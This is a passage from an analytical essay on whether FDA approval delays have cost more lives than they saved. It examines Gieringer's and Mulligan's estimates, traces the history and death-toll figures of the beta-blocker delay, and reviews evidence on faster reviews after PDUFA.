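| Orabilex | United States, 1958–64 | Poisoning of X-ray patients | 25–100 | |
| Stalinon | France, 1954 | Brain inflammation | 110 | |

The total is about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries in thirty years. Gieringer estimated that if the United States had suffered at the same rate as other developed countries, it would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries, or 3,000 casualties a decade. He rounded this up generously to 5,000 in an ordinary decade and 10,000 in a very bad one.

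He doubted that the FDA deserved credit for most of this. Thalidomide was the only drug behind a major disaster that the FDA had kept off the market, and he thought the agency had been lucky. Researchers later tested thalidomide in 22 animal experiments and missed the birth defects in 13 of them, so it might well have passed further laboratory tests. The dangerous inhalers contained an unusually strong dose of an old drug, and no company had applied to sell that strength in the United States. Clioquinol had been sold there for years, though the FDA had made it prescription-only in 1961.

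Even at 10,000 casualties prevented a decade, most of them injuries, the benefit is less than half of Gieringer's lowest estimate of deaths from delay. He concluded that the post-1962 system did far more harm than good, but warned readers to treat the numbers with caution. He wanted to let companies sell unapproved drugs with a clear warning on the label. He accepted that antibiotics might need stricter rules, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can infect other people.

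The list probably leaves out a good deal of harm. The foreign countries in his comparison had regulators too, so the comparison can't show what would happen without one. The list also omits drugs that companies dropped during testing because they expected the FDA to refuse them.

Gieringer also counted only disasters that somebody had noticed. Doctors noticed thalidomide because it caused severe limb malformations, which are otherwise very rare. But the victims of a wrongly approved drug can be as hard to identify as the victims of wrongful delay. If a heart drug raised the death rate among heart patients by a few percent, each death would look like a result of the disease, and without a controlled trial probably nobody would blame the drug.

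### Mulligan and untested substitutes

Mulligan returned to Peltzman's question in *Peltzman Revisited* (final version published in 2022). He studied two more recent cases in which the losses from keeping products off the market seemed easier to measure, rather than estimating the effect of the 1962 law again.

One was generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that have lost their patents. Doctors have years of experience with the originals, so keeping copies off the market does little to protect patients from useless treatments. Mulligan found that after the FDA began approving generics faster in 2017, prices fell, and consumers gained more than society lost through weaker incentives to invent drugs. This supports Peltzman's general view of the FDA, but it has little to do with deaths from delay.

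The other case was the COVID-19 vaccines, for which Mulligan estimated what an extra six months of delay would have cost the United States. He assumed that COVID was killing 500,000 Americans a year and that a vaccine would prevent 90 percent of those deaths, which implies 225,000 deaths in six months. Many of the people who died were old or already ill, so he valued each life at $2.1 million, far below the usual figure of about $10 million. This put the total cost of the delay at $0.47 trillion.

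He thought even this was too low, because people without a vaccine try to avoid infection by closing schools, stopping work and putting off seeing a doctor. Including the cost of these measures raised the total to between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, and deaths accounted for less than half of it. The FDA requires evidence that a vaccine is safe and effective, but nobody had to prove that closing schools was either. *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls this a "rarely considered point" and connects it with the invisible graveyard.

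The same reasoning applies to ordinary drugs. Someone who can't get a new medicine usually takes an older one, which may be more dangerous or may work nearly as well. An estimate that compares a new drug with no treatment will be wrong in either case. Mulligan's six-month delay was hypothetical, so the 225,000 deaths are not an estimate of how many people died waiting for the FDA to approve the vaccines.

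### The estimate of 102 million deaths

A far larger estimate now circulating online is that 102 million people died between 1962 and 2024 while waiting for drugs that the FDA later approved, with an uncertainty range of 37 million to 214 million.

Most of the difference between this estimate and Gieringer's tens of thousands of deaths per decade comes from their scope. The larger estimate covers the whole world and assumes a delay of 8.2 years, the average time from a drug passing its safety tests to its approval. Gieringer's figures can be scaled up to match. His rate of 1.85 to 3.78 deaths per 100,000, applied to an average world population of about 5.5 billion with the same delay, gives 52 million to 106 million deaths over the 62 years.

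The calculation depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the FDA was the reason patients everywhere had to wait, although other countries have their own regulators and many people in poor countries can't get drugs the FDA approved decades ago. The other is that the efficacy requirement caused all 8.2 years of delay, although even the Competitive Enterprise Institute accepts that companies would do much of the testing anyway.

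An even bigger problem is that the estimate, like Kazman's question, counts only drugs that turned out to work. When a drug passes its safety tests, nobody knows whether it will be the one in ten that wins approval. If companies could sell all ten at that point, some patients would get the one that works 8.2 years early, and others would take one of the other nine instead of a treatment that worked.

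The same calculation predicts another 416 million deaths in the future, on the theory that the efficacy requirement has delayed the end of disease by 8.2 years. That is about 51 million deaths for each year of delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the prediction depends on drugs eventually preventing most deaths. *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, a related paper that uses the same 8.2-year figure, estimates that a different system of drug trials would save 10.7 billion lives by bringing medical progress forward by 212 years.

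### How much a total can prove

Wardell and Lasagna described an experiment that would settle the question for a single drug. Researchers would introduce the drug in randomly chosen communities, withhold it from others and compare patients' outcomes. Nobody has done this for drug regulation as a whole, so none of these totals has a control group. Britain was the closest thing to a control group, but it adopted stricter rules of its own in 1971. Studies of the FDA's faster approvals after 1992 at least compare the agency with its own earlier record.

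Even if drugs saved only a quarter as many lives as Gieringer estimated, delaying all of them by a year would still cause about 9,000 to 19,000 American deaths a decade. The totals are rough, but they make it hard to argue that long delays to useful drugs are harmless.

It is much harder to show that caution caused more deaths than it prevented. Gieringer's lowest estimate of deaths from delay is 21,000 a decade, and his highest estimate of casualties avoided is 10,000. On those figures, the FDA would have prevented as many deaths as it caused if it had also prevented 11,000 deaths a decade, or 1,100 a year, that were not in his list of disasters. One widely used heart drug with an unnoticed side effect could cause that many deaths. On his highest estimate of deaths from delay, the FDA would need to have prevented 110,000 unlisted deaths a decade, which is far less likely.

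A single kind of drug can also account for most of the total. Gieringer estimated that the late approval of beta blockers for heart attack patients caused 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, about as many as he expected a one-year delay of every new drug to cause in a decade.

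## The beta-blocker case

Critics of the FDA cite beta blockers more often than any other delayed drug. Their estimates of how many Americans died from the delay range from about 4,000 to 119,000, mostly because the critics disagree about how long it lasted. The lowest estimate is based on a delay of seven months, and the highest ones are based on delays of about six years or more.

### Propranolol and its rivals

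Adrenaline and related hormones make the heart beat faster and harder by acting on beta receptors. A beta blocker occupies those receptors, so the heart does less work and needs less oxygen. This relieves angina, the chest pain caused by too little oxygen reaching the heart muscle. It also lowers blood pressure and steadies some irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, the damaged muscle can develop a fatal rhythm, and a beta blocker makes that less likely. But the drugs can be dangerous for people with asthma, and a badly damaged heart may depend on the stimulation they block.

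Propranolol, sold as Inderal, was the first beta blocker on the American market. Gieringer wrote that the FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Britain, and many critics have used the same dates. The gap was slightly shorter. A copy of the FDA's approval record on the website DrugFuture dates the approval to 13 November 1967, and Wardell (1978), in *A Close Inspection of the 'Calm Look'*, put the British lead at about 29 months.

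The FDA first approved propranolol mainly for disorders of heart rhythm, and approved its more common uses later. According to the 2026 newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the agency waited until 1978 to approve the drug for hypertension (high blood pressure) and angina. That date is wrong for both uses. Wardell, a critic of the agency, dated the hypertension approval to May 1976.

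Approval for angina came even earlier. An *Inderal advertisement* (1976) lists angina as an approved use and says many patients had poor prospects "until 1973". The U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974) includes a March 1974 paper on the approval of propranolol for angina by Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau.

| Drug and use | Britain | United States |
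| --- | --- | --- |
| Propranolol, first approval | 1965 | November 1967 |
| Propranolol for angina | About 1966 | About 1973 |
| Propranolol for hypertension | February 1969 | May 1976 |
| Practolol | 1970 | Never |
| Timolol tablets | June 1974 | November 1981 |

Even by the corrected dates, American patients waited about seven years longer than British patients for each of propranolol's two main uses. By the end of 1976, Britain had introduced ten beta blockers, though it had withdrawn one and restricted another. The United States had only propranolol until metoprolol followed in 1978.

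### Evidence that beta blockers prevent deaths

The famous death figures concern the use of beta blockers to keep heart attack survivors from dying of another attack, which none of these dates covers. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) reported the first large trial of this use. Researchers in several countries gave either practolol or a placebo to 3,038 patients, starting one to four weeks after the heart attack. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which.

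Significantly fewer patients died on practolol, and sudden deaths in particular fell. Almost all of the benefit was in patients whose heart attack had damaged the front wall of the heart, although subgroup results are often flukes. The researchers had planned to enrol 4,000 people and treat each for at least a year, but they stopped early because practolol was causing serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. They thought the benefit came from blocking beta receptors, not from anything peculiar to practolol, and recommended using a different beta blocker.

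A Norwegian trial reported in April 1981 persuaded the FDA. It assigned 1,884 survivors of heart attacks to timolol or a placebo, starting one to four weeks after the attack, and followed them for 17 months on average. There were 152 deaths in the placebo group and 98 in the timolol group. Pedersen (1981) also counted only the deaths that occurred while patients were taking their tablets or within 28 days of stopping. That left 117 deaths on placebo and 67 on timolol, a 39 percent reduction in the estimated risk of dying. This second count may overstate the drug's effect, since patients who stop taking a tablet are often the sickest, but the full count also shows a large benefit.

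Meanwhile, the US National Institutes of Health was running the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT) to test whether taking propranolol regularly would reduce deaths from all causes. According to the drug's label, as reproduced by DrugCentral, 31 American centres and one in Canada enrolled 3,837 people, none with a history of severe heart failure. The organisers stopped the trial early, in October 1981, because the benefit was already clear. Over about two years, 9.8 percent of the placebo group died, compared with 7.2 percent of those on propranolol.

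*Randomised trial comparing propranolol with atenolol in immediate treatment* (Wilcox, Roland and colleagues, 1980) describes an earlier, less encouraging trial, in which 388 patients received propranolol, atenolol or a placebo as soon as they reached a coronary care unit. After a year, deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. But many patients had dropped out of treatment, and the trial was too small to detect a benefit like the one in BHAT.

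Even a very large trial of immediate treatment later found only a modest effect. In *Randomised trial of intravenous atenolol among 16 027 cases* (1986), 3.89 percent of treated patients died of heart or blood-vessel disease in the first week, compared with 4.57 percent of the control group. The true reduction could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter. These two trials started treatment within hours of the attack, so they don't contradict the long-term results from Norway and the United States, but they show that a doctor reading the literature in 1980 had reason to be unsure.

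### The tumour dispute

Donald Kennedy, the FDA commissioner, defended the delay in approving more beta blockers in 1978, in a passage that the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes. The agency suspected that several of the drugs caused tumours, so it had required long-term animal studies before clinical use. Some did look like potential causes of cancer. Kennedy argued that a great many people would take beta blockers for years, and that the FDA had spared them "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure".

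The suspicion had some basis, because the first beta blocker sold in Britain, pronethalol, had caused tumours in mice. Its maker replaced it with propranolol. But Wardell thought the FDA's response was a disaster. By his account, the agency and the companies spent about seven years on questions of safety and efficacy that others had already answered, while researchers abroad had moved on to preventing deaths.

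For people who had just had a heart attack, Wardell was probably right. Propranolol prevented 26 deaths per 1,000 patients in BHAT, so a cancer risk would have had to kill about one patient in 40 over the same period to cancel the benefit. Someone with slightly raised blood pressure has much less to gain and might take the drug for thirty years, so a far smaller risk would matter. The FDA could have demanded long animal studies for that use and been quicker about heart attacks. (Doctors have since given beta blockers to many millions of people, and no clear cancer risk has emerged.)

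However, the FDA didn't have the BHAT figures when it imposed the requirement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute describes a ten-year delay, from 1967 to 1976, in approving beta blockers "to reduce heart attacks", but in 1967 no good trial had shown that they prevented deaths among people who had had a heart attack.

### From 10,000 lives to 100,000 deaths

The most quoted figure comes from Wardell, who was writing about practolol. In 1978 he wrote that its proper use after heart attacks could be saving 10,000 American lives a year, citing a letter he had written in February 1976. A year later he raised this to "at least 10,000 lives a year", provided doctors used the drug optimally. Other writers then dropped both the condition and the drug's name. An entry on Econlib, an economics website, attributes the saving of at least 10,000 lives a year to beta blockers in general.

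When the FDA approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, it estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer used that figure instead, and calculated that 4,000 to 5,800 people had died in the seven months since the Norwegian trial came out. He then pointed to evidence from 1974 that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks. Counting from that date, he put the delay at seven years and the toll at 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

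The figure of 100,000 deaths predates the calculation usually given for it. The Wall Street Journal ran an editorial headed "100,000 Killed" on 2 November 1981, before the FDA had approved timolol, and the FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hayes, answered it in a letter. Later columns derived the same number differently. In *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, Williams (2018) wrote that the FDA had boasted in 1981 that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. He concluded that "as many as 100,000 people died" waiting, which implies a delay of about six years. An almost identical passage in The Patriot Post (2011) used the more cautious "might have died".

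Williams also called timolol the first beta-blocker the FDA approved. It was the first the agency approved for preventing second heart attacks, but propranolol had already been on sale for fourteen years.

The blog post *How many people has the FDA killed today?* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2014) gives an even higher figure of 119,000 deaths, which it credits to Louis Lasagna. The post describes the delay as eight years and gives no calculation. But 119,000 is exactly seven times 17,000, so the estimate probably comes from the yearly figure that Williams used.

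| Source | Drug | Lives saved per year | Length of delay | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wardell | Practolol | At least 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Gieringer, shorter delay | Timolol | 6,500–10,000 | 7 months | 4,000–5,800 |
| Gieringer, longer delay | Beta blockers | 6,500–10,000 | 7 years | 45,000–70,000 |
| Williams | Beta blockers | Up to 17,000 | About 6 years (implied) | Up to 100,000 |
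| Lasagna, as reported by the blog | Beta blockers | 17,000 (implied) | 7 years (implied) | 119,000 |

The 2026 essay on AI does not use these totals, but it attributes thousands of deaths a year to the delays in approving propranolol for hypertension and angina "and related beta-blocker delays", and never mentions second heart attacks. Wardell and Gieringer based their yearly figures on heart attack survivors, so the essay applies them to a different group of patients.

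That matters because propranolol's benefits were different for the other two uses. In angina, trials had mainly shown that it reduced attacks of pain and improved patients' ability to exercise. In hypertension, lowering blood pressure prevents deaths, but American doctors already had other drugs that lowered it. Propranolol's late approval for hypertension would therefore have caused only the deaths that it could have prevented and the other drugs could not. Neither the essay nor any estimate in the table includes that number.

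### When the FDA could have acted

Gieringer's larger total depends on counting the delay from 1974. The evidence then came from trials of alprenolol, which were much smaller than the practolol trial and tested a drug that Americans couldn't get. A fairer starting date is September 1975, when the practolol results came out, which makes the delay a little over six years.

Even in 1975, nobody had shown that timolol or propranolol prevented deaths after a heart attack, so the FDA would have had to approve one drug because another had worked. Some experts were ready to reason this way. Wardell quotes the cardiologist John Ross, who thought the practolol results were convincing enough for doctors to consider propranolol seriously for all patients with damage to the front of the heart. Wardell acknowledges that no trial of propranolol for this purpose had finished.

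The inference was reasonable, but it didn't hold for every beta blocker. British doctors had been able to prescribe oxprenolol since 1970. When the European Infarction Study tested it after heart attacks in the early 1980s, slightly more patients died on oxprenolol than on placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but there was no sign that the drug saved lives. If the FDA had approved the entire class in 1975, it would have approved some drugs that worked much less well than others.

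Critics can fairly reply that the FDA was partly to blame for the missing evidence. Wardell complained that neither practolol nor alprenolol was available in the United States even for research. He also described how, in 1969, an FDA reviewer blocked the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevented deaths after heart attacks, by asking for more data until the company gave up. The National Institutes of Health began its own aspirin trial five years later, at a cost of $16 million.

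The aspirin trial that ended in 1980 found no reduction in deaths, and only later, larger trials showed that aspirin helps. An earlier trial might therefore not have saved anyone straight away. But a regulator that prevents trials can't fairly defend itself by citing the lack of them.

If the FDA was right to wait for a trial of the drug it was approving, it is to blame for at most the seven months of delay after the Norwegian results, and part of that time was needed to review the data. If a careful review takes two months, the avoidable delay was five months, and Gieringer's estimate of 4,000 to 5,800 deaths falls to about 2,700 to 4,200.

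### Could doctors have used propranolol?

Propranolol was in American pharmacies throughout these years. Any doctor who believed the practolol trial could have prescribed propranolol off-label after a heart attack. Gieringer conceded this in a footnote but added that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, and this use was also unproven. The law also barred the manufacturer from mentioning this use on the label.

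This is a problem for the larger estimates, which assume that the evidence about practolol was good enough to justify giving other beta blockers to heart attack patients. If it was, it also justified prescribing propranolol, and many of the deaths resulted from doctors' caution as well as the FDA's. If the evidence was too weak for doctors to act on, it is hard to blame the FDA for not acting on it.

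The FDA bears some responsibility, because doctors rely on its approval as a signal and it withheld that approval. Doctors also had particular reasons to be careful with this drug. Propranolol can worsen heart failure, and these patients had just suffered heart damage. The 1976 label warned that it could bring on heart failure even in some patients who had never had it. A doctor who prescribed the drug off-label to someone recovering from a heart attack would have found it hard to justify the decision if the patient died.

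Some heart attack survivors were already benefiting from beta-blockers before November 1981. Many people who have heart attacks also have angina or high blood pressure, and the FDA had approved propranolol for angina in about 1973 and for high blood pressure in about 1976. An estimate that treats every survivor as untreated until November 1981 counts those patients as victims of a delay that didn't affect them.

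### How many patients would have taken it

The yearly figures also depend on how many people would have used the drug. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, American hospitals admitted about 700,000 heart attack patients a year in the late 1980s, and 9 percent of them died there, leaving 637,000 survivors. If all of the survivors had taken propranolol and done as well on it as the patients in BHAT, about 16,600 fewer would have died over the following two years.

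This is very close to the 17,000 lives a year behind the highest estimates. Based on the American trial's results, the toll could have reached 100,000 only if almost every heart attack survivor would have started taking a beta blocker as soon as the delay began. Some couldn't have taken one because they had asthma or severe heart failure. The FDA's range of 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year would require 40 to 60 percent of survivors to take one.

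Actual use was lower than that for a long time. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found that only 21 percent of elderly heart attack survivors in New Jersey who were suitable for a beta blocker received one between 1987 and 1992. If the same share of all survivors had taken propranolol, it would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or roughly 24,000 over seven years. The Norwegian trial found a benefit more than twice as large as BHAT's, which would raise the total to about 54,000. BHAT is the better guide for American patients, but Gieringer's 45,000 is possible.

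Slow uptake doesn't necessarily make a delay less deadly. If a late approval pushes the entire rise in use back by seven years, as Gieringer also assumes in the wider estimate, the total loss is still seven times the number of lives the drug saves each year at full use.

That reasoning probably overstates the loss for beta blockers, though. It assumes that approval led doctors to start prescribing them, but many may have been waiting for the 1981 trials. It also assumes that the drugs would save as many lives per patient once everyone was taking them. By the time most American heart attack survivors left hospital with a beta blocker, other treatments had improved, leaving fewer deaths to prevent.

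### The harm that practolol did

Practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and a few lost their sight. In others, the lining of the abdomen thickened and could block the bowel. British doctors prescribed the drug for about four years before recognising the pattern, because the reactions appeared only after long use. Gieringer's count of about 1,000 British casualties consists of people who made claims, and about 100 of the claims were severe.

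If Americans had taken practolol as often as the British did, the larger US population would have led to about 4,000 claims, 400 of them severe. Some victims probably never made a claim. Wardell knew about the reactions and still thought practolol had an "extremely high benefit/risk ratio" for heart attack patients. He expected the toxicity to be small and controllable, and thought patients would accept it in return for a better chance of survival.

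This is convincing as a comparison between practolol and no treatment. Saving 10,000 lives a year would justify even several thousand severe injuries, and doctors who knew what to look for could have stopped the drug at the first sign of a reaction. But the practolol researchers had compared it with other beta blockers and concluded that doctors should use one of the others. According to propranolol's 1976 label, nobody had conclusively linked propranolol to the reactions seen with practolol. If another beta blocker could save the same patients without blinding anyone, approving practolol would have added injuries and saved few extra lives.

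British patients weren't getting practolol for this purpose either. By the time the trial showed that it saved lives, Britain was restricting it to injections in hospital. So Wardell's figure of 10,000 lives a year is his estimate of what Americans could have gained from a treatment that Britain had also decided not to allow, rather than a measure of drug lag in the strict sense.

Practolol is therefore poor evidence that the FDA was too cautious. It went on sale in Britain in 1970 and injured people there for years, while the FDA kept it out of American pharmacies. The strongest complaint against the FDA is that it was also slow to approve safer beta-blockers.

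### Do beta blockers still save lives after heart attacks?

Recent trials have raised doubts about whether many heart attack patients need beta blockers. REDUCE-AMI, published in 2024, included 5,020 patients, mostly in Sweden, whose hearts still pumped normally. Half were assigned to a beta blocker and half to none. After a median of three and a half years, 7.9 percent of the beta-blocker group and 8.3 percent of the other group had died or had another heart attack, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

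Two larger studies followed in August 2025, with differing results. REBOOT, with about 8,500 patients in Spain and Italy, found no reduction in a combined count of deaths, new heart attacks and admissions for heart failure. BETAMI-DANBLOCK, with 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark, found that 14.2 percent of those on beta blockers died or had a serious heart or circulatory problem, against 16.3 percent of those not on them. Most of that difference came from fewer new heart attacks, and death rates were almost the same.

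Researchers then pooled the individual records from these and other trials. Among 17,801 patients whose hearts pumped normally, beta blockers made no clear difference to the combined rate of death, heart attack and heart failure. In a separate pooled analysis of 1,885 patients whose hearts pumped slightly less well than normal, the drugs reduced that rate by about a quarter.

The FDA's delay may well have done harm. In the 1970s doctors had no routine way to reopen the blocked artery that causes a heart attack, so more of the muscle died and the scar was more likely to set off a fatal rhythm. Today's patients usually get a stent within hours, followed by drugs that prevent clots and lower cholesterol. About 4 percent of the REDUCE-AMI patients assigned no beta-blocker died in three and a half years, compared with 16 percent of the placebo group in the Norwegian timolol trial in less than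 half that time.

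## What happened when the FDA approved drugs faster

Every estimate of deaths from the beta-blocker delay compares the real FDA with a hypothetical faster one. In 1992 Congress sped up the real agency by passing the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), so researchers could compare drugs from before and after the change.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under PDUFA, a drug company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval, plus yearly fees for its factories and products. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* puts the application fee at $573,500 in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the FDA may spend this money only on reviewing drugs, and the fees must supplement its existing funding.

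In return, the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. It has six months for priority drugs, which it expects to improve significantly on existing treatments. For standard drugs it originally had twelve months, which was later cut to ten. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still can't sell the drug, and the agency can meet a deadline by rejecting the application. But the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, and by 2001 they covered nearly half the cost of drug reviews, so the FDA had a strong reason to keep its promise.

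After ten years, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the results in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). The report says that the FDA's review staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300, and that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. However, the median for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose again after 1998, from about 13 months to 20.

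Reviews were already getting faster before PDUFA. Grabowski and Wang cite a study by Ernst Berndt and colleagues, who found that review times fell by ten months between 1992 and 2002 and attributed about two-thirds of that drop to the law. By that estimate, the law brought the typical new drug to market nearly seven months sooner.

Fees don't always speed up approvals. Mulligan recounts that Congress set up a similar scheme for generic drugs in 2012, and the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. A backlog of thousands of applications may explain part of the rise. Mulligan suggests that PDUFA worked because manufacturers, patients and the FDA all gained from it, whereas faster approval of generics takes money from companies whose patents have expired.

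### Ahead of Europe and Canada

By the 2000s the FDA was usually faster than its foreign counterparts. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared how long regulators took to complete their first reviews of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. The median was 303 days at the FDA, 352 in Canada and 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the 190 drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, the United States approved 121 first. A follow-up covering 2011 to 2015 found a median total review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency.

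Drug companies are partly responsible for the early American approvals, because they choose where to apply first and the United States is their biggest market, but that doesn't explain the shorter reviews. Critics who cite Wardell's comparisons with Britain are describing an agency that has since changed a great deal.

### Life-years gained and lost

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, probably the source of Bailey's claim about speedy approvals, Philipson and colleagues tried to work out whether the extra speed was worth it. They used sales figures and review times to estimate how much people gained from getting drugs earlier. By their estimate, manufacturers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, for a total of $14 billion to $31 billion. The published figure of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years is this total divided by about $100,000 per life-year.

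Between a third and a half of those life-years therefore represent drug company profits, which may pay for future research but aren't extra years that patients lived. Converted at the same rate, consumers' gains alone come to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years.

The upper bound of about 56,000 life-years lost to withdrawn drugs assumes that PDUFA caused every withdrawal and that none of those drugs helped anyone. Both assumptions overstate the law's harm. Even so, the lowest estimate of consumers' gains exceeds the highest estimate of losses, although the margin is much narrower than it appears from the published totals.

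The total harm from faster approval could be higher than 56,000, however, because that figure leaves out drugs that turned out to be dangerous but stayed on the market, as most dangerous drugs do.

### Risks that trials miss

GAO's *FDA Drug Review* (1990) tracked changes to the labels of new drugs approved between 1976 and 1985. Of the 198 drugs with enough data, 102 had serious risks that nobody had identified before approval, including heart failure, liver failure, birth defects and blindness. By September 1989, only six of the 102 had left the market. The FDA judged that the benefits of the other 96 still outweighed their risks.

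This doesn't mean that half of all approvals were mistakes. The auditors didn't count how many patients the drugs had harmed, and the health department complained that the report would frighten people away from lifesaving medicines over reactions that might be extremely rare. But the FDA still missed serious risks at a time when it took an average of 29 months to review a drug.

A longer review would not have caught many of these harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that any of them will have liver failure is only 45 percent, and doctors could easily attribute a single case to another cause. If two million people then take the drug, about 400 will have liver failure. Reviewers could spend another year reading the trial results without learning anything about this risk. They would need a far bigger trial, or a good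 system for noticing harm after the drug goes on sale.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines might still lead reviewers to miss things they would have caught with more time. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and the three researchers published a correction that July.

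KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The rate for the other 226 drugs was 5 percent. The original figures were 14 percent and 3 percent. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

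Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so even a few errors matter. If the deadline drugs had done as well as the rest, about nine fewer would have had a severe problem over thirteen years.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and those drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The researchers suspected that reviewers were rushing the final stage, when the agency settles the wording of the label and plans how to manage known risks.

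In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this data set also contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored other obvious explanations. After they corrected for both, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier work.

Even if Carpenter is right, his finding is mainly an argument against rigid deadlines. The drugs that did better included ones the FDA had approved well before the deadline. An agency that could spend another month on a difficult application without risking its funding might avoid most of the problem and still be much faster than it was in the 1980s.

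### Reported reactions

Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, measured the effect of speed more directly in *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008), using reports of serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Drugs that were reviewed faster had more of these reports, even after she controlled for how widely each drug was used, how novel it was and whether it had first gone on sale abroad, among other things.

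The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* summarises her figures. The 310 drugs in the study drew 96,751 reports of serious reactions, including 17,797 deaths, in their first two years on the market. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths.

The average drug in the study had about 57 reported deaths, so an 11 percent increase is roughly six more. A drug that saves eight lives a year would save more people than that by arriving ten months earlier. But doctors don't report every reaction. If they reported only one death in ten, the drug would have to save about 76 lives a year to offset the extra deaths. A heart drug like timolol would easily save enough lives in either case, but a sixth antihistamine wouldn't. Olson stressed that any extra risk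 has to be weighed against a drug's benefits.

Grabowski and Wang did a similar analysis of 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 and found no clear link between review time and serious reactions. One version of their calculation suggested that cutting a year from a review led to 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year, but they thought a few unusual drugs might explain that result. Both studies relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, which can't show whether a drug caused a death. Since two studies of many of the same drugs disagree, the effect of review speed on safety is probably modest.

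Both studies found more reported reactions to drugs with a shorter lag between their first launch anywhere and their American launch. Grabowski and Wang estimated that a drug arriving a year after its foreign launch had 20 fewer serious reactions a year than one launched first in the United States, compared with an average of 60. Olson's results are more mixed, because she also found more reactions to drugs that had first gone on sale abroad. Still, a long lag gives American regulators time to learn from what happens to patients elsewhere, as they did with practolol. This benefit depends on other countries' patients taking a drug first, and now Americans are often the first to take it.

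### More evidence for some diseases than for others

The same delay can be disastrous for people with one disease and hardly matter to people with another. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) presents the final version of the calculation that Tabarrok discussed, covering 25 of the most lethal diseases.

"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" estimates that the best limit on a useless drug's chance of passing its trial is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By those estimates, the FDA's usual limit of 2.5 percent is too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

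A looser limit also allows smaller trials. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a useful drug under the 2.5 percent rule. With a 25 percent limit, it would need about 360. That could shorten trials for rare diseases by years, because patients are hard to find.

The drawback is that more useless drugs get through. If half of the drugs in such trials work, 45 good ones and about 12 useless ones would pass out of every hundred tested. If only a fifth work, 18 good ones and 20 useless ones would pass. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer might accept those odds, particularly with no other treatment to give up. But insurers would pay for many drugs that did nothing, and recruiting patients for later trials would be harder once the drugs were on sale.

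The FDA already adjusts its demands in this way, though less precisely. Since 1992 it has been able to approve a drug for a life-threatening disease on indirect evidence, such as how long a tumour takes to start growing again, and ask for further trials afterwards. In 1998 it approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin in under five months, knowing that it could cause heart failure, and put a black-box warning on the label. A study by the free-market Manhattan Institute found that the divisions for cancer and antiviral drugs worked about twice as fast as the average between 2004 and 2012, with no extra resources and no loss of safety.

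### Faster review, same trials

Overall, Congress seems to have been right to speed up reviews. Patients got useful drugs months earlier, and researchers who looked hard for a cost in safety found either a modest one or none. The share of drugs that later left the market for safety reasons barely changed, rising from 3.10 percent in the eight years before PDUFA to 3.47 percent in the eight years after, according to GAO. (The auditors also found a jump from 1.56 percent for drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34 percent for those approved in 1997–2000, but the FDA objected that so few withdrawals made four-year comparisons unreliable.)

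PDUFA achieved this by shortening the time between a company's application and the FDA's decision. Companies still had to run the trials, and Grabowski and Wang note that the average number of patients in them grew. For most drugs the trials take much longer than the review, so the law did not address the largest part of the wait. Its success is a good reason to hire enough reviewers, but it doesn't show whether the FDA could safely demand less evidence.

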